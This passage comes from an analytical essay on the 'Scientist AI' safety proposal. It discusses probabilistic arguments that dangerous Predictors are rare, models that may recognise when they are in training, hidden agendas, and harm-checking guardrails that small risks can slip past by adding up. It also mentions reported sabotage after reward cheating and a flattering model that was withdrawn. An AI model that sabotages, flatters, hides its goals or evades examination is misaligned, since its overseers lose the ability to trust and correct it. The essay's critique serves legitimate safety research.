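R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. According to the paper, neither number is directly computable in practice, so the proof reduces the question of safety to whether both are small.

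They think R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a disaster requires it to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They call these numbers illustrative, and their proof doesn't assume independence.

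It is doubtful that these errors would be independent. A Predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery will make the same error in every conversation, so the 10,000 errors are really one. The CoinRun agent's missed coins also had a common cause. According to an appendix to the 2026 paper, dangerous Predictors may not be so rare if the errors that matter for harm are ones a network can easily make without moving to another group. If the error comes from the data, so that even the ideal answers share it, the proof doesn't help, because the safety of the ideal answers is a separate assumption.

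In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. Rarity alone is not very reassuring, since networks that play Go well are also extremely rare among random ones, and training finds them. The argument therefore depends mostly on C. The authors expect C to be small because training never scores a Predictor for its effects on the world, so any drift toward dangerous Predictors would be accidental.

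Anthropic's experiment on cheating shows that such accidents can be large, since nothing in the training had rewarded the sabotage. Bengio and colleagues can answer that Anthropic's model had first learned to imitate people, which is why they would not start from a pre-trained language model. That is a good answer for the system they eventually want, but it doesn't cover their planned short-term version, a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model.

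They also intend the Predictor to state its reasons in plain language, with a probability for each step, so that people can look for signs of a hidden agenda. They accept that the network may contain knowledge that never appears in those statements. Such a network would have to make coordinated errors, so the argument returns to R and C.

The paper suggests a way to refute its argument. Researchers would train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would show that R isn't small, but finding none would not prove that it is. Researchers would also have to consider whether a network can tell that it is being examined. In a 2026 experiment with ordinary language models, researchers at LawZero found that the models can recognize certain kinds of noise in their own internal activity. Engineers often add one of these kinds during training, so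 the LawZero researchers discuss whether a model could use it to recognize that it is in training. The experiment did not test a Scientist AI, but it bears on how much testing one could reveal.

### A predictor in a loop

A user can turn Scientist AI into an agent without changing it. The 2025 paper describes a program that runs it in a loop, like the model that prepared the contract, and asks what an agent would do next to reach some goal. The question contains the goal, and the program's log serves as memory. The Predictor itself still has no goal or memory, but the combined system pursues a goal as it acts in the user's email.

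In 2026 Bengio and colleagues say outright that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. When the podcast host Robert Wiblin suggested to Bengio that the idea was more consistent with agency than people had appreciated, Bengio agreed and said that his presentation of it "could have been better". So the loop refutes only the claim that a system built on a non-agentic Predictor must itself be non-agentic, which Bengio no longer makes.

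They propose using the Predictor as a guardrail against the danger. Before the program acts, the Predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the program blocks the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several, gives the example of installing a software patch. The paper would add independent checks and operational controls, which seems wise, since otherwise the same Predictor might both suggest the patch and approve it.

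The guardrail compares acting with doing nothing, so it works best when doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is unsafe when, for example, it leaves a security hole unpatched. According to the 2026 paper, such cases need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the program blocks any action that raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.02 or more, and each of 1,000 actions raises them by 0.01. If the increases add, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A disaster with odds of one in a million would then have a chance of about 2 percent, although no single action reached the threshold. The authors suggest a fixed risk budget for the whole series of actions but leave the details to later work.

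*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the proposal would fail in the same ways as agentic AI and that its method has practical and theoretical faults. The loop gives the first criticism some support, because a bad goal in the question can do much of the damage that a bad goal in the network could, although people can read a goal in the question, unlike one in the network.

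### Competition

A company whose AI only answers questions may lose to one whose AI carries out tasks. The 2025 paper describes how competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems.

Part of Bengio and colleagues' reply is that science doesn't need agents. The system can propose the experiments that would best distinguish between rival theories, people can carry them out, and the results can go into the next round of data. This is plausible for research, where people already want to control the experiments, but less convincing for a customer who wants a program repaired without having to do it herself.

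They also offer the guardrail, which companies could put around the agents they already sell. That would help with competition, but only because customers would still get an agent. In the 2025 paper, they otherwise rely on international coordination. They hope that countries will find it easier to agree on rules if a safer system already provides many of the benefits, though the Predictor's design cannot make them agree.

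### What the theories of function add

Suppose LawZero builds the Predictor exactly as planned. An intentional theorist will say that its function is to give honest probabilities, so an answer slanted to sway the reader is a malfunction. She may also say that its makers have a clearer concept of what they are making than an engineer who calls a model a tool but can't say what would show that it isn't one.

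The 2026 paper uses symmetry to define what it means for a forecaster to have no stake in the outcome. For example, a token might move along a line one step at a time, with a forecast of "right" making a step to the right more likely. A forecaster could bring the token to position 5 by forecasting "right" whenever the token is to the left of 5 and "left" whenever it is to the right. Swapping left and right turns position 3 into −3, so if the prior treats the two directions alike, a forecaster that is indifferent between them must lean left at −3 exactly as much as it leans right at 3. The forecaster that steers toward 5 fails this test because it leans right at both positions.

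The definition has a gap, because a forecaster that steers the token to 0 treats left and right alike and so passes. The paper also presents the definition as a specification, not a practical test, and applies it to the training process because any real network will make some lopsided errors. But the definition does specify what would count as failure, as Thomasson requires of a maker's concept.

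The etiological theory is the closest of the three to the proposal, since consequence-invariant training is in effect a rule about selection. If training never favors an answer for its effect on the world, producing that effect can't become the answer's function. A forecast that started a run on a bank would harm depositors just as much, but the harm would be a by-product, like the noise a heart makes. The rule doesn't cover selection between models, however. If LawZero withdrew a Predictor because its advice had turned out badly, as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, people would be selecting Predictors by their consequences even though the training algorithm never did.

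Use-based theorists will look at how people plan to use the Predictor. A user might ask it for a probability, check an agent's actions with it, or use it to drive a loop, in which case its function can include choosing the next step. On the ICE theory, the user needs a justification for each plan. If its assumptions are true, an argument that the Predictor is honest supports the first plan well and the second somewhat less. It does little to justify the third, because an honest answer to "What would a successful thief do next?" would still give the loop a plan for theft.

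None of these verdicts changes what we should expect the Predictor to do. To predict its behavior, we would look at how its makers trained it, what they found when they tested it, and what program calls it. The word "tool" adds nothing to these facts, though it may be a fair summary for someone who doesn't know them. The 2025 paper uses the word that way, to distinguish a useful tool from a dangerous competitor. But the word fits the Predictor at most, and companies sell whole systems. A buyer who hears that a product is only a tool should ask whether any part of it acts on the Predictor's answers.
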